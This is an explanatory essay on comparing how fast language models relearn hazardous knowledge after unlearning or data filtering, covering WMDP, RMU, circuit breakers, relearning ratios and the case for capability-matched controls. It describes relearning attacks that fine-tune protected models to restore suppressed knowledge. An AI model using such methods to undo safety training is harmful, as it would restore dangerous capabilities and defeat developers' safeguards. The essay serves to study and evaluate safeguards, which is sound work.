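# Capability-matched controls in comparisons of how fast language models relearn hazardous knowledge

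## What a relearning comparison measures

In a relearning comparison, researchers train two or more language models further on the same subject and compare how fast each one learns it. Researchers use it mainly in AI safety. A developer may want a model to know nothing about dangerous pathogens, for instance, and may have tried to keep that knowledge out or remove it later. The comparison is supposed to show whether the model still holds the knowledge in some hidden form, and how much work it would take to restore it. Training a finished model further on new text is called fine-tuning, and the subject the developer wants the model not to know is called the target domain.

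The question matters most for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and change. Training such a model to refuse dangerous requests does little good if a user can train the refusal away. Researchers therefore test a safeguard by fine-tuning the protected model on text from the target domain and watching its performance recover. They call this adversarial fine-tuning, or a relearning attack.

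### The experiment

Published experiments use harmless stand-ins for the dangerous material. The most common test is the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark, or WMDP, introduced in *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024). It has 3,668 four-choice questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemistry, so guessing scores 25%. The questions cover precursors to hazardous knowledge, components of it and closely related topics, and experts removed anything they considered sensitive. A low score is decent evidence that a model lacks the underlying facts, but a model with a high score is not necessarily dangerous because, as Li and colleagues point out, it may be unable to combine the facts into a working sequence of steps. The format can also give away answers. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) found in *Deep Ignorance* that always picking the longest answer scores 46% on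 the biology questions. They switched to a subset of 868 questions that other models could not guess from the options alone, and to a version that hides the options and compares the probability the model assigns to each answer.

For example, O'Brien and colleagues attacked models of 6.9 billion parameters by fine-tuning them on the WMDP biology "forget set", a collection of scientific papers that was also a source of questions for the WMDP benchmark. The training ran through the collection twice, for 305 million tokens in all (a token is a word or a piece of one). Each step used 16 passages of up to 2,048 tokens, or at most about 33,000 tokens, so the attack took close to 10,000 steps and about 17 hours on two high-end processors. They attacked each model four times, twice adjusting all its weights and twice adjusting only a small set of added ones, and plotted the average score against the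 amount of training. Other experiments plot the loss on held-out target text, which measures how badly the model predicts the next token. Both methods produce a curve for each model, and the researchers compare the curves.

### Filtering and unlearning

Most of these studies compare two kinds of safeguard. One is data filtering, in which the developer removes target-domain text from the corpus and trains the model on what is left. O'Brien and colleagues had a language model extract key terms from the 24,453 documents of the forget set, then searched the training corpus for documents containing two or more of them. In the full version of their pipeline, a smaller text classifier determines which of these flagged documents to remove. The stricter version removes every flagged document, which amounted to 8.42% of the documents in the main training corpus. A model trained on the remaining data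 is a filtered model, and its counterpart trained on everything is the unfiltered baseline.

Because no filter catches every relevant page, a filtered model only approximates a never-exposed model, one that saw no target-domain text. The approximation was probably good for this test, since the blocklist came from the same papers that later served as attack material. A developer would find it harder to filter for a hazard that has no such collection of papers.

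Unlearning starts from a model that has already trained on the full corpus and alters it to suppress the target domain. Two methods dominate, and both work on activations, the vectors of numbers that a network computes at each layer while it reads. Li and colleagues introduced Representation Misdirection for Unlearning, or RMU, together with the benchmark. Write $h(x)$ for the activations of the model being altered at some chosen layer, on token $x$, and $h_0(x)$ for those of a frozen copy of the original. RMU fine-tunes the model to minimise

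$$\mathbb{E}_{x \in \text{forget}}\,\lVert h(x) - c\,u\rVert^2 \;+\; \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{x \in \text{retain}}\,\lVert h(x) - h_0(x)\rVert^2 .$$

Here $u$ is a random direction, drawn once and then fixed, $c$ is a large constant, and $\alpha$ sets the balance between the terms. The first term pushes the activations on hazardous text towards a large random vector that the later layers cannot process. The second keeps the activations on ordinary text close to their original values. *Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow*, a LessWrong post, describes the method as scrambling the activations on hazardous data and leaving them alone elsewhere. On Zephyr-7B, an open seven-billion-parameter model, RMU cut accuracy on the WMDP biology questions from 63.7% to 31.2%, while accuracy on MMLU, a broad exam in academic subjects, fell only from 58.1% to 57.1%.

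Circuit breaking replaces the random target with a condition on angles. Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, penalise the cosine similarity between new and old activations on harmful text,

$$\max\!\left(0,\; \frac{h(x)\cdot h_0(x)}{\lVert h(x)\rVert\,\lVert h_0(x)\rVert}\right),$$

which falls to zero once the two vectors are at right angles. A retain term like RMU's protects benign text, and its weight grows during training, from nothing at the start until it equals that of the penalty. Zou and colleagues preferred this to a random target partly because RMU's constant needs a lot of tuning. They built the method to interrupt harmful answers under attack, not to delete a field of knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues nonetheless chose it as the main rival to filtering, because earlier benchmarking had found it the most tamper-resistant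 of the methods applied after training.

Both objectives require the model's activations to change on certain inputs, without requiring that the knowledge be removed. A small change to the weights may meet this requirement while leaving most of what the model learned in place. Li and colleagues acknowledge that because RMU changes only three layers, it "perhaps obfuscates knowledge more than unlearns it". Latent knowledge is target knowledge that remains in the weights although the model does not show it.

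Asking a model questions cannot settle whether it retains hidden knowledge. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) showed this in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* with a small model trained on English and Korean, where Korean was the target for unlearning. Using text in both languages, they trained it to copy the outputs of a model that had read only English, until the two agreed almost perfectly. They then fine-tuned both on Korean for 500 steps, and the first model learned Korean much faster than the English-only model it had copied. A third model, which started from random weights and copied the same outputs, learned at about the same pace as the English-only model. Two models can therefore behave alike and still respond very differently to training, which is the reason for measuring relearning.

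### Tokens to threshold, and two ratios

To turn a curve into a number, fix a threshold $\tau$ and ask when the model gets there. Let $L_M(t)$ be the target-domain loss of model $M$ after $t$ tokens of fine-tuning. Its tokens to threshold are

$$T(M) = \min\{\,t : L_M(t) \le \tau\,\}.$$

For accuracy, the inequality is reversed. If a model has not reached the threshold when the budget runs out, the experiment gives only a lower bound on $T(M)$.

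Two ratios of such numbers do most of the work in what follows. The durability ratio compares safeguards:

$$D = \frac{T(\text{filtered})}{T(\text{unlearned})}.$$

Savings compare an unlearned model with one that starts from nothing:

$$S = 1 - \frac{T(\text{unlearned})}{T(\text{never-exposed})}.$$

In an invented example, an unlearned model reaches the threshold after 20 million tokens, a filtered model after 200 million, and a never-exposed model after 250 million. The durability ratio is 10. Savings are 0.92, meaning that the unlearned model needed 92% fewer tokens than the never-exposed model. Savings would be zero if the two models needed the same number of tokens, and negative if the unlearned model needed more.

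These numbers suggest two conclusions, which need separate evidence. The first is that the safeguard makes an attacker do more training. O'Brien and colleagues make this kind of claim when they report that filtering withstands over ten times as much fine-tuning as the alternatives. If the filtered model does need ten times the tokens, an attacker who starts from it has to train on that many, whatever the reason for the delay. The reason may matter a good deal to the developer, who will want to know whether filtering also removed harmless biology that users wanted.

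Fast relearning shows that an unlearned model still holds hazardous knowledge only if the speed comes from what the model stored about the target domain, rather than from something else that makes it learn quickly. Any gain that comes from the fine-tuning text itself is new learning, and models also differ in how fast they learn new material.

The conclusions can also conflict. If the subject is easy, a never-exposed model might reach the threshold after a million tokens. An unlearned model that needed the same million tokens would show zero savings, a perfect result for removal, but would give almost no protection.

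### Where the never-exposed yardstick comes from

The practice of comparing with a model that never saw the data comes from privacy research, where the problem was to delete particular people's records from a trained network on request, without training it again. The ideal result was the network that retraining without those records would have produced. In *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Net* (2019), which dealt with image classifiers, Golatkar, Achille and Soatto treated the retrained model as the gold standard and wanted no test to be able to distinguish the altered weights from retrained ones. The formal definition in *A Survey on Machine Unlearning* (2024) likewise requires the unlearned and retrained models to follow identical or indistinguishable distributions.

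Golatkar and colleagues noted that some facts about deleted data can be inferred without it. If the data are photographs of faces, for example, the deleted ones probably show two eyes, and a network does not violate anyone's privacy by reflecting that. A network has failed to forget only if it holds information about the deleted data that the retained data could not have supplied.

Relearning speed began in this literature as one of several checks. *Forgetting Outside the Box* (2020) compares the relearning times of different deletion methods and also measures how closely each network's outputs match those of the retrained network. *Scissorhands* (2024) counts the epochs, or passes through the data, that a network needs to regain its performance on the deleted examples. *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay* (Tran and Woo, 2026) adds up the excess error over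 the whole relearning curve instead of using a performance threshold.

In *Fast-NTK*, Li, Hsu and colleagues (2023) made image classifiers forget one class, then counted the epochs these classifiers and the retrained models needed to bring their loss on that class below 0.05. With 100 images per class, one network treated with their own method took 21.0 epochs and its retrained counterpart took 21.2, so savings were about 0.01. With 500 images per class, a cruder method that simply maximises the loss on the unwanted class led to relearning in 77.2 epochs, against 4.8 for retraining, so savings were roughly minus 15. The network relearned slowly because the crude method had severely damaged its general ability. Its accuracy on the classes it was supposed to keep was 14%, against 85% for the retrained model. On the largest network in the study, no model reached the threshold within 100 epochs,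 including the retrained one, so savings cannot be computed.

### More than exposure

The privacy test, which compares relearning speed against a model retrained without the deleted data, is harder to interpret when researchers apply it to whole fields of knowledge. Golatkar and colleagues assumed that the data to be deleted made up a small part of the total. Under that assumption, the retrained model has seen nearly everything the original saw, so any difference in relearning speed plausibly reflects the deleted records. A developer who removes a scientific subject deletes much more. The deleted text also teaches vocabulary, methods and facts from neighboring, harmless science, and a model trained without it may be worse at learning the target domain for reasons unrelated to any hazard. In causal terms, the difference in speed is the total effect of exposure to the deleted text, and stored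 target knowledge is only the direct part of that effect.

Tran and Woo's argument for their metric does not separate the influence of the deleted data from the influence of other relevant data. They reason from transfer learning that a model pretrained on relevant data learns a new task faster than a randomly initialized one, even when both start out equally bad at it, so fast relearning should reveal the lingering influence of the deleted data. The premise is sound, but the relevant data need not be the deleted data. A model trained on plenty of general biology will learn virology quickly even if it was never trained on any virology.

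The amount of training can differ as well. In the Korean experiment, the original model was trained on two billion tokens, half of them Korean, and the never-exposed model only on the billion in English. Part of its slowness could come from having had half the training. Lee and colleagues ran a second version on arithmetic, with multiplication and division as the target domain. They replaced the missing problems with extra English text and trained both models for 1,000 steps. The altered model again relearned faster, so a shortage of training cannot fully explain the difference there. O'Brien and colleagues also trained every model on the same amount of text, 550 billion tokens, but the subject matter of that text still differed.

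A never-exposed model that lacks adjacent knowledge makes savings look too large, while an unlearned model damaged by the unlearning procedure makes them look too small. In the invented example, if a never-exposed model with as much general biology knowledge as the unlearned one needed 25 million tokens instead of 250 million, savings would drop from 0.92 to 0.2. The attacker would still need the same amount of training, and the durability ratio would still be 10, but most of the evidence for latent knowledge would disappear. This hypothetical model is a capability-matched control, meaning that it differs from the unlearned model in its exposure to the target domain but matches it in benign capability, which covers language skill, reasoning and adjacent science.

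## How other knowledge and model size change relearning speed

Suppose two language models were trained on no medical text, but one was trained on a lot of biology and the other mostly on history. If researchers fine-tune both on medical papers, the model trained on biology will probably reach a given threshold sooner, although neither had any medical knowledge to recover. Its advantage could come from vocabulary and concepts that biology shares with medicine, from reusable internal features, from inferring medical facts from biological ones, or from being better at learning from text.

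### Learning a subject quickly without having seen it

A language model learns by predicting each token of a text and adjusting its weights according to the error. For example, a model might train on the sentence "Metformin lowers blood sugar mainly by reducing glucose production in the liver." A model that has already trained on biology associates blood sugar with glucose, and glucose with the liver. Most of its error comes from the link between metformin and glucose production, so most of the update goes into learning that medical fact. A model that hasn't trained on biology also predicts "glucose" and "liver" badly, so part of its update goes into linking those words.

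Shared vocabulary matters even more directly when researchers measure loss, because the average covers every token in the test text. Let $w_a$ and $w_t$ be the shares of tokens that belong to adjacent science and to the target domain. Let $\Delta L_a$ and $\Delta L_t$ be a filtered model's excess loss on those tokens, relative to the unfiltered baseline. If both models predict ordinary words equally well, the total excess is

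$$\Delta L = w_a\,\Delta L_a + w_t\,\Delta L_t .$$

Suppose that 20% of the tokens in a medical abstract are biology and 10% are specifically medical, and that the filtered model's excess loss is 0.5 on the biology tokens and 1.0 on the medical ones. Each group adds 0.1 to the average loss, so half of the gap that fine-tuning has to close comes from missing biology knowledge. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions is less affected by this problem, because a model can pick the right answer while predicting the surrounding words badly.

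Networks also reuse features, the patterns they compute from their input to make a prediction. One feature might respond to the names of organs, another to descriptions of a dose and its effect. Fine-tuning can connect existing features to new outputs with a small change in the weights, but it has to build any useful ones that are missing first.

Some evidence suggests that language models use many of the same features for medicine and biology. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) removed medical documents from a training corpus and, at regular intervals during training, took a step that raised the model's loss on some of them. When these steps shared the optimizer's running statistics with the ordinary training steps, the model's loss on biology abstracts rose by 25.6 relative to an unfiltered model of the same size, while its loss on general text barely changed. With separate statistics, biology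 loss rose by only 0.57. The damage to medicine in the shared-statistics variant was shallow, though, because nearly all of the extra medical loss disappeared within the first few steps of fine-tuning.

A second piece of evidence, from *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026), is weaker than it looks. Rathi and Radford trained models on text without medical content and fitted a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's activations, to each one. The probes separated medical tokens from other tokens almost as well as a probe on an unfiltered model did, and the difference shrank as models grew. Rathi and Radford suspect that the filtered models were separating words they had trained on from words they had not, so the result may not show that they had a ready-made concept of medicine. Probes on the same models did poorly at distinguishing neurology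 from infectious disease, which a useful set of medical features would have allowed.

A model can infer some facts from others it already knows. If it knows that the kidneys clear a certain drug from the blood, it can work out that a patient with failing kidneys may need a smaller dose, even if it has never read medical advice saying so. Such a model gets some questions right before fine-tuning starts, and each new fact it learns may let it answer several more.

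Finally, some models learn more from each token on any subject. Size, length of training and choice of optimizer affect this. The never-exposed model in Lee and colleagues' Korean experiment was at this kind of disadvantage because it had trained on less text. Filtering does not have to cause such a disadvantage. The filtered models that Glarou and Jaggi trained predicted general text slightly better than unfiltered models of the same size, presumably because the same training budget covered more general text.

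### Image models retrained without the deleted data

Privacy research offers cleaner evidence because researchers can delete a labelled class or person and retrain. In *Source-Free Class Relearning*, Dehghani, Piantanida and Shateri (2026) trained image classifiers without one of their classes, then tried to restore that class without using any images.

An image classifier has an extractor, which turns a picture into a vector, and a head, which assigns the vector to a class. Dehghani and colleagues froze the extractor and trained only the head. They first drew random vectors and used the head to sort them into the remaining classes. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, they collected 500,000 vectors for each remaining class. From each class, they took the 500 vectors that the head classified with the least confidence and relabelled them as the missing class. They also kept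 the 500 classified with the most confidence under their own labels, to preserve performance on the remaining classes. Then they trained the head on these vectors and tested it on real pictures.

Before the procedure, the retrained CIFAR-10 networks scored 0% on the missing class. Afterwards, they recognised 32.7% of its pictures on average, with a range from 12.2% to 54.1% depending on the class. Accuracy on the other nine classes fell from 95.2% to 92.4%. The average recovery was 46.7% on CIFAR-100 (100 classes) and 39.4% on TinyImageNet (200 classes).

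Neither the extractor nor the random vectors contained anything derived from the missing class. The extractor had learned to tell the other classes apart, and the features it used evidently put many pictures of the missing class in a region of their own. Part of the recovery probably came from elimination, with the head learning to assign pictures that resembled none of the other classes to the missing one. That would also explain why the procedure recovered nothing from retrained CIFAR-100 networks that lacked five or ten classes, since elimination cannot tell several missing classes apart. Dehghani and colleagues warn that assigning the vectors to several missing classes is ambiguous and makes this version of their test fragile.

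They ran the same procedure on networks that had been trained on the class and then unlearned it. The table gives the average accuracy on the deleted class after the procedure. Before the procedure, every network in the table scored below 4% on average.

| Network | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | TinyImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained without the class | 32.7% | 46.7% | 39.4% |
| Fine-tuned on the other classes | 32.0% | 33.5% | 37.8% |
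| Negative Gradient+ | 23.1% | 69.3% | 30.6% |
| Bad Teacher | 96.2% | 97.1% | 44.2% |

Negative Gradient+ raises the loss on the deleted class while lowering it on the others. Bad Teacher makes the network imitate an incompetent model whenever it sees the deleted class. On CIFAR-10, Bad Teacher clearly left some knowledge of the class in the networks, because they recovered three times as much as networks retrained without the class. Networks fine-tuned on the other classes went from 0% to 32.0% accuracy on the deleted class, but this doesn't show that they failed to forget it, because the retrained networks did just as well. Negative Gradient+ networks recovered less than the retrained ones, which may be because the method damaged them. Before the recovery procedure, their accuracy on the retained classes was 88.6%, against 95.2% for the retrained networks.

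To separate the two explanations, Dehghani and colleagues combine recovery of the deleted class and preservation of the others into a score between 0 and 1, then subtract the score of a network retrained without that class. If the difference is near zero, they advise against reading a high score as evidence of leftover structure. Matching the class matters because the retrained networks' scores ranged from 0.22 to 0.69 on CIFAR-10, depending on the class. They emphasise each method's worst class because they designed the test to find failures. The average results are milder, and on TinyImageNet eight of the ten unlearning methods they tested left networks that recovered less than the retrained ones.

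These experiments measure how much of a class returns, not how quickly. But they show that a model can appear to remember a class it was never trained on, and that the size of this effect varies by class.

In some tasks, a model retrained without the deleted data still does well on that data with no relearning. Chen, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Forget the Data, Keep the Capability*, studied re-identification, in which a network turns a photograph of a pedestrian into a vector and ranks other photographs by how close their vectors are. They deleted half of the 751 people in the training set of the standard Market-1501 collection and retrained the network on four pictures of each remaining person. Given a photograph of a deleted person, the retrained network ranked another photograph of that person first in 90.3% of queries.

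The network had learned to compare people and could apply this skill to people it had never seen. Its mean average precision, a measure of ranking quality out of 100, was 77.3 on the deleted people and 71.4 on the strangers in the test set. The comparison is rough because the two groups make up different search pools, but the network seems to have treated the deleted people much like other strangers. The original network, which had trained on the deleted people, scored 99.9 on them, so exposure accounts for the difference between 77.3 and 99.9. An auditor who expected a network that had properly forgotten these people to score zero would have been badly wrong. Some of the skill also came from ImageNet, a large general collection of photographs, because Chen and colleagues started every network from weights trained on it.

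When Chen and colleagues retrained ordinary image classifiers without some of their classes, the classifiers scored 0% on those classes. A classifier has to name the class, and these had not learned to use the missing names. Re-identification requires no name, because the model only has to match two photographs. Language models are arguably closer to the re-identification case, since they can already write any answer to a multiple-choice question and fine-tuning only has to change which one they give.

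### What language models show

Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, argue that training on retained data alone can teach a model the data it was supposed to forget. They used TOFU, a benchmark of questions about 200 invented authors, and Phi-1.5, a Microsoft language model released before TOFU existed. They wrote 2,000 multiple-choice questions, ten for each author, fine-tuned the model on 100, 200 or 500 of them, and tested it on others. Accuracy on the held-out questions rose significantly, although the model could not have stored anything about the invented authors before fine-tuning.

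Feng and colleagues attribute the rise to spurious correlations, regularities in the benchmark that carry over from one question to another. The model may also have got better at the multiple-choice format with practice, and the way the questions were divided may have contributed. If the split was random and ignored authors, 500 training questions would include at least one about each of roughly 94% of the authors, and a question about an author's birthplace may well help with one about the same author's language. Under any of these explanations the gain is new learning, and it would appear in an unlearned model as well. An evaluator who measured it only in the unlearned model might mistake it for latent knowledge.

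The filtered models in *DETER* also learned very quickly. The largest had 1.03 billion parameters and had trained on about 20 billion tokens from a corpus with its most medical fifth removed. Glarou and Jaggi then fine-tuned it on PubMed, a database of biomedical papers. It needed only 0.10 million tokens, about the length of a novel, to match the PubMed loss of a model trained on the full corpus. So little text cannot plausibly replace everything the missing fifth would have taught, so most of the gap in loss must have been easy to close in other ways. The model may have mainly needed to adapt to the style of research papers, and it could draw on the biology it still knew.

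The model may also have known some medicine already, because the filter left medical passages in documents that were mostly about something else. A model can learn a lot from a little text of this kind. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2, an early language model, could produce basic French although its training documents were in English, with only stray French phrases.

Token filtering removes such passages by deleting medical words wherever they appear. In *DETER*, the largest model trained this way needed 0.23 million tokens to reach the same threshold, more than twice as many as the model trained with whole documents removed. The token-filtered model had also lost more biology, so it could have relearned more slowly because of that loss or because its medical knowledge was removed more cleanly. This comparison can't separate the two explanations.

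A direct test would train several language models on the same total amount of text, with nothing from the target domain and varying amounts of adjacent science, and then fine-tune them all. None of these experiments does that. The mechanisms are plausible, and the image results show how large the effect of other knowledge can be, but its size in language models is unknown.

### Model size

Rathi and Radford trained models from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters and fine-tuned each on medical papers until it matched an unfiltered model of its own size. Larger models needed fewer fine-tuning samples as a proportion of their pretraining compute. Larger models may learn medicine faster, but this proportion would fall with model size even if they did not.

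Developers who want the best model for a given amount of compute train on roughly 20 tokens per parameter. A model with $N$ parameters then trains on about $20N$ tokens. If it needs $T$ tokens of fine-tuning to reach the threshold, the share is

$$\frac{T}{20N}.$$

The share is the same when measured in compute, because the compute per training token is roughly proportional to $N$ in both phases and cancels out. When $T$ stays constant, doubling the model size halves the share. On a log-log plot of the share against model size, a slope of minus one therefore means that model size did not affect the number of tokens.

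The token counts for the document-filtered models in *DETER* illustrate this. Glarou and Jaggi report the tokens to threshold, and the other columns are calculated from them.

| Parameters | Tokens to threshold | Share of pretraining tokens | Fine-tuning compute, smallest model = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 million | 0.0058% | 1.0 |
| 224 million | 0.12 million | 0.0027% | 1.8 |
| 521 million | 0.12 million | 0.0012% | 4.3 |
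| 1,030 million | 0.10 million | 0.0005% | 7.0 |

From the smallest model to the largest, the share falls roughly twelvefold, while the number of tokens falls by less than a quarter. Most of the drop in the share comes from the roughly ninefold increase in model size. The compute needed for the attack rises sevenfold because a larger model uses more compute per token. The token count matters when target-domain text is scarce, and the compute matters when processors are scarce. The share is useful for comparing how much training it takes to restore the knowledge with how much it takes to train a model from scratch.

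Even the small fall in the token count is hard to interpret. The threshold at each size was the loss of the unfiltered model of that size. Larger models usually have lower loss, so the larger filtered models reached a harder target in slightly fewer tokens, which suggests that larger models learn faster. But they were also pretrained on nine times as much text, presumably including nine times as much of the medical text that the filter missed. Glarou and Jaggi trained each model only once, so the difference between 0.13 and 0.10 million tokens could also be partly due to chance.

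Other safeguards show the opposite trend. With token filtering, the count rose from 0.16 million in the smallest model to 0.23 million in the largest, although the largest model also had more of its text removed. When Glarou and Jaggi actively trained against medicine during pretraining, the count rose from 0.39 to 2.09 million. Researchers therefore cannot use a standard correction for size to compare a small filtered model with a large unlearned one. They have to compare models of the same size, and the resulting ratio may hold only at that size. For example, Rathi and Radford found that the gap between filtering and RMU widened as models grew.

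### When to correct for lost biology

Researchers can hold model size and training length constant, as O'Brien and colleagues did. Knowledge of adjacent science is harder to control for, because the filter causes part of the loss of biology knowledge that slows relearning. Statisticians call such a variable a mediator, because it carries part of the filter's effect on relearning speed.

Let $T(e, b)$ be the tokens to threshold of a model with exposure $e$ to the target domain, which is 1 if it saw the text and 0 if it did not, and adjacent knowledge $b$. Write $b_1$ for the adjacent knowledge that the full corpus provides and $b_0$ for what is left after filtering. Suppose for now that unlearning leaves adjacent knowledge and the ability to learn intact. The total effect compares the models as they are:

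$$\text{total effect} = \frac{T(0, b_0)}{T(1, b_1)} .$$

This is the durability ratio, except that a real filtered model has usually seen a little of the target text. The direct effect gives the never-exposed model its biology back:

$$\text{direct effect} = \frac{T(0, b_1)}{T(1, b_1)} .$$

Savings measured against a capability-matched control equal 1 minus the reciprocal of the direct effect.

The total effect is the right measure for estimating an attacker's effort, because no developer releases the hypothetical model with its biology knowledge restored. Correcting for the lost knowledge would subtract part of the protection that the safeguard provides, even though the loss itself is undesirable.

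The uncorrected durability ratio can badly mislead about whether a model still stores the target knowledge. Suppose unlearning removed all of the target knowledge and left the model's general knowledge of biology intact. The model would still relearn faster than a filtered model that had lost that general knowledge, so the ratio would be above 1. Only a control with the same general knowledge of biology would show that no target knowledge remained. Golatkar and colleagues' standard for forgetting also supports using such a control, because developers mean to retain general knowledge of biology.

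One serious objection to matching, however, concerns how researchers choose the control. They might pick an existing filtered model whose biology score equals that of the unlearned model. Filtering removed biology text from that model's training data, so something else must have raised its score, perhaps a larger network or longer training. Either could make it learn any subject faster. The control would then reach the threshold too soon, and the unlearned model would appear to retain less knowledge than it does. Statisticians know from other fields that adjusting for a variable the treatment has changed can introduce bias. Training the control on additional biology text is safer than selecting a model by its score, because it changes biology knowledge directly.

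The boundary between adjacent science and the target domain is also unclear. If the target is medicine, a textbook on how the body breaks down chemicals is biology, but it also covers much of what a doctor needs to know about drugs. Training the control on the book teaches it part of the target domain, but omitting it may leave the control without biology that the unlearned model has. Any matched comparison depends on where researchers draw this line, and they could reasonably draw it in different places and get different estimates of how much knowledge the same unlearned model still stores.

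None of this seems to me to outweigh the basic argument for matching when the claim is about storage.

### Splitting a sixfold gap

In an invented example, a filtered model needs 90 million tokens to reach the threshold and an unlearned model needs 15 million. A never-exposed model with its adjacent biology restored needs 45 million. The durability ratio is 90/15, or 6, and it splits into two factors:

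$$\frac{90}{15} = \frac{90}{45} \times \frac{45}{15} = 2 \times 3 .$$

Lacking biology knowledge doubles relearning time, and lacking the stored hazardous knowledge triples that. Savings fall from 0.83 to 0.67 when the matched control replaces the filtered model as the baseline.

Because the factors multiply, their logarithms add, and each has a share of the gap on a logarithmic scale. Biology accounts for $\ln 2 / \ln 6$, or 39%, and stored knowledge for $\ln 3 / \ln 6$, or 61%. Biology has the larger share when the gap is measured in tokens. Restoring biology removes 45 million, or 60%, of the 75 million tokens that separate the filtered model from the unlearned one, and stored knowledge removes the other 30 million. Both calculations are correct, so such a percentage means little unless its scale is stated. The logarithmic scale fits better if each advantage speeds up learning by some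 factor, which a ratio such as durability already assumes.

The split also assumes that knowing biology helps a model equally whether or not it has stored target knowledge. This may be false, because a model that still holds the answers may have little need to work them out from biology. Testing a fourth model, an unlearned one that had also lost the adjacent biology, would help to check this. If it needed 30 million tokens, the factors would again be 2 and 3. If it needed only 20 million, losing biology would slow an unlearned model by a factor of 1.33, and stored knowledge would account for a factor of 4.5 among models with poor biology knowledge. The share of stored knowledge on the logarithmic scale would then be 84% instead of 61%. In that case there would be no single correct split, and researchers should report the factor of 3 as applying to models with intact biology knowledge.

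Everything else about the models has to be equal too. If the text used to restore biology contained some of the target domain, 45 million is too low and the factor for stored knowledge is too small. If the text restored only part of the biology, the factor is too large. Unlearning must not have slowed the model's learning in general, as the crude method in *Fast-NTK* did to its image classifiers, because then the 15 million would understate how much is stored. The models should have the same size and the same amount of training, and each should have its own best learning rate. Glarou and Jaggi chose the rate separately for each model so that the model reached the threshold as early as possible, as did Rathi and Radford.

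The factors also apply only to the loss threshold at which they were measured. At first, the loss may fall mostly because the model is learning vocabulary and style, which a model with good biology knowledge picks up quickly. Reaching a stricter threshold may depend more on particular facts, which gives a larger advantage to a model that already has them stored. The same three models could then show a factor of 3 for stored knowledge at one threshold and 5 at another.

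## What filtering and unlearning do to neighbouring science

Filters also remove text that merely resembles the target domain, and unlearning changes weights and activations that other subjects also use. Either can reduce a model's knowledge of neighbouring subjects, which may change how quickly it relearns the target domain.

### Benign text that filters remove

A filter's recall is the share of target-domain documents that it removes, and its precision is the share of removed documents that belong to the target domain. Raising recall usually lowers precision. O'Brien and colleagues chose to over-filter because they worried about missing hazardous text. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) report that their filter had 44% precision at 98% recall, so more than half of the documents it flagged were benign.

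The figure probably flatters the filter, because precision depends on how common the target is. If target documents make up a share $\pi$ of the corpus, and the filter has recall $r$ and removes a share $q$ of all documents, then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi r}{q}.$$

The strict version of O'Brien and colleagues' filter, which used only a keyword blocklist, removed 8.42% of the documents in the main training corpus. If 44% of those were on target and recall was 98%, about 3.8% of the corpus would concern biothreat-related science, which is hard to believe of ordinary web text. If the true share were 0.5%, at the same recall, about 6% of the removed documents would be on target, and the filter would have removed 7.9% of the corpus as benign documents.

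Because the blocklist came from biology papers, most of the benign documents it caught were probably about biology or medicine. In the last 50 billion tokens of training, for which O'Brien and colleagues favoured instructive and specialised text, the blocklist flagged 9.36% of documents. A classifier they had trained to tell hazard-related documents from general biology then cleared nearly half of these, leaving 4.96% of documents flagged. For the 500 billion tokens before that, they filtered the training data for both of their filtered models with the blocklist alone.

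### Biology scores of filtered models

O'Brien and colleagues measured the side effects of filtering on separate parts of the MMLU exam. One part covers 53 of the exam's 57 subjects and leaves out biology. Another covers high-school and college biology, which they chose to represent benign knowledge that a developer wants to keep. They describe filtering's effect on general capabilities as minor, about the same as that of circuit breaking. They report no apparent net degradation outside biology, which they summarise as "no observed degradation to unrelated capabilities".

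This is good evidence against broad damage. A model that had become worse at learning in general would probably have done worse on law, history and mathematics too. But biology is related to the removed material, and the biology test is much less sensitive. Its two subjects have about 450 questions between them. If two models each answer about half correctly, the difference between their scores has a standard error of roughly 3.3 percentage points, so a real loss of five points could easily go unnoticed. Comparing the models question by question would reduce this error somewhat. School biology is also the part of the field that a model is most likely to learn from documents that no blocklist would catch.

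The split also leaves virology and medical genetics out of both parts, because they overlap with the WMDP questions. This keeps the biology score from measuring the target knowledge, but these fields are the closest to it, so a filter this imprecise would do the most harm there. If the filtered models had lost much harmless virology, neither score would show it. An exam taken before fine-tuning also doesn't measure how fast a model learns afterwards.

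More sensitive tests do show that filtering can damage neighbouring science with little effect on other subjects. Glarou and Jaggi measured their filtered models' loss on the correct answers to MMLU biology questions. At the four model sizes they tested, it was between 0.30 and 0.49 higher than in unfiltered models, while loss on the exam's other science subjects and its non-science subjects changed by between −0.10 and +0.03. Their filter was much less selective than O'Brien and colleagues', since it removed a fifth of the corpus, so the size of the effect may not carry over.

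On running text, the filter even raised the loss more for biology than for medicine. The increase on abstracts from non-medical biology was 1.29 times the increase on PubMed in one comparison and 1.41 times in another. The exam questions gave the opposite result. For the smallest model, filtering raised the loss by 1.39 on medical answers and by 0.49 on biological ones. Perhaps the filter removed a lot of general scientific prose, which both kinds of paper resemble, while exam answers depend more on particular medical facts. Whatever the reason, how selective the filter looks depends heavily on whether it is tested on running text or exam questions.

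### Removing words instead of documents

Rathi and Radford used biology loss as a warning sign. They measured it on papers from bioRxiv, a biology preprint server, after removing medical documents and then any remaining medical words. A rise in this loss therefore meant that the model had become worse at biology rather than at medicine.

They then trained 521-million-parameter models on many versions of the same corpus, moving their classifier's threshold to remove between 3% and 50% of all tokens. In one series they removed whole documents, and in another they removed individual tokens. For any given medical loss, the models trained with token filtering had lower biology loss than those trained with document filtering.

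If a 1,000-token article about cell membranes contains a 40-token passage on a heart drug, a document filter must either keep the passage or discard 960 tokens of biology with it, whereas a token filter can remove just the passage. Rathi and Radford tried two methods of token filtering. In one, the model still reads the medical tokens but is not trained to predict them. In the other, a placeholder replaces them, so the model never sees them, although the surrounding sentence may then make less sense.

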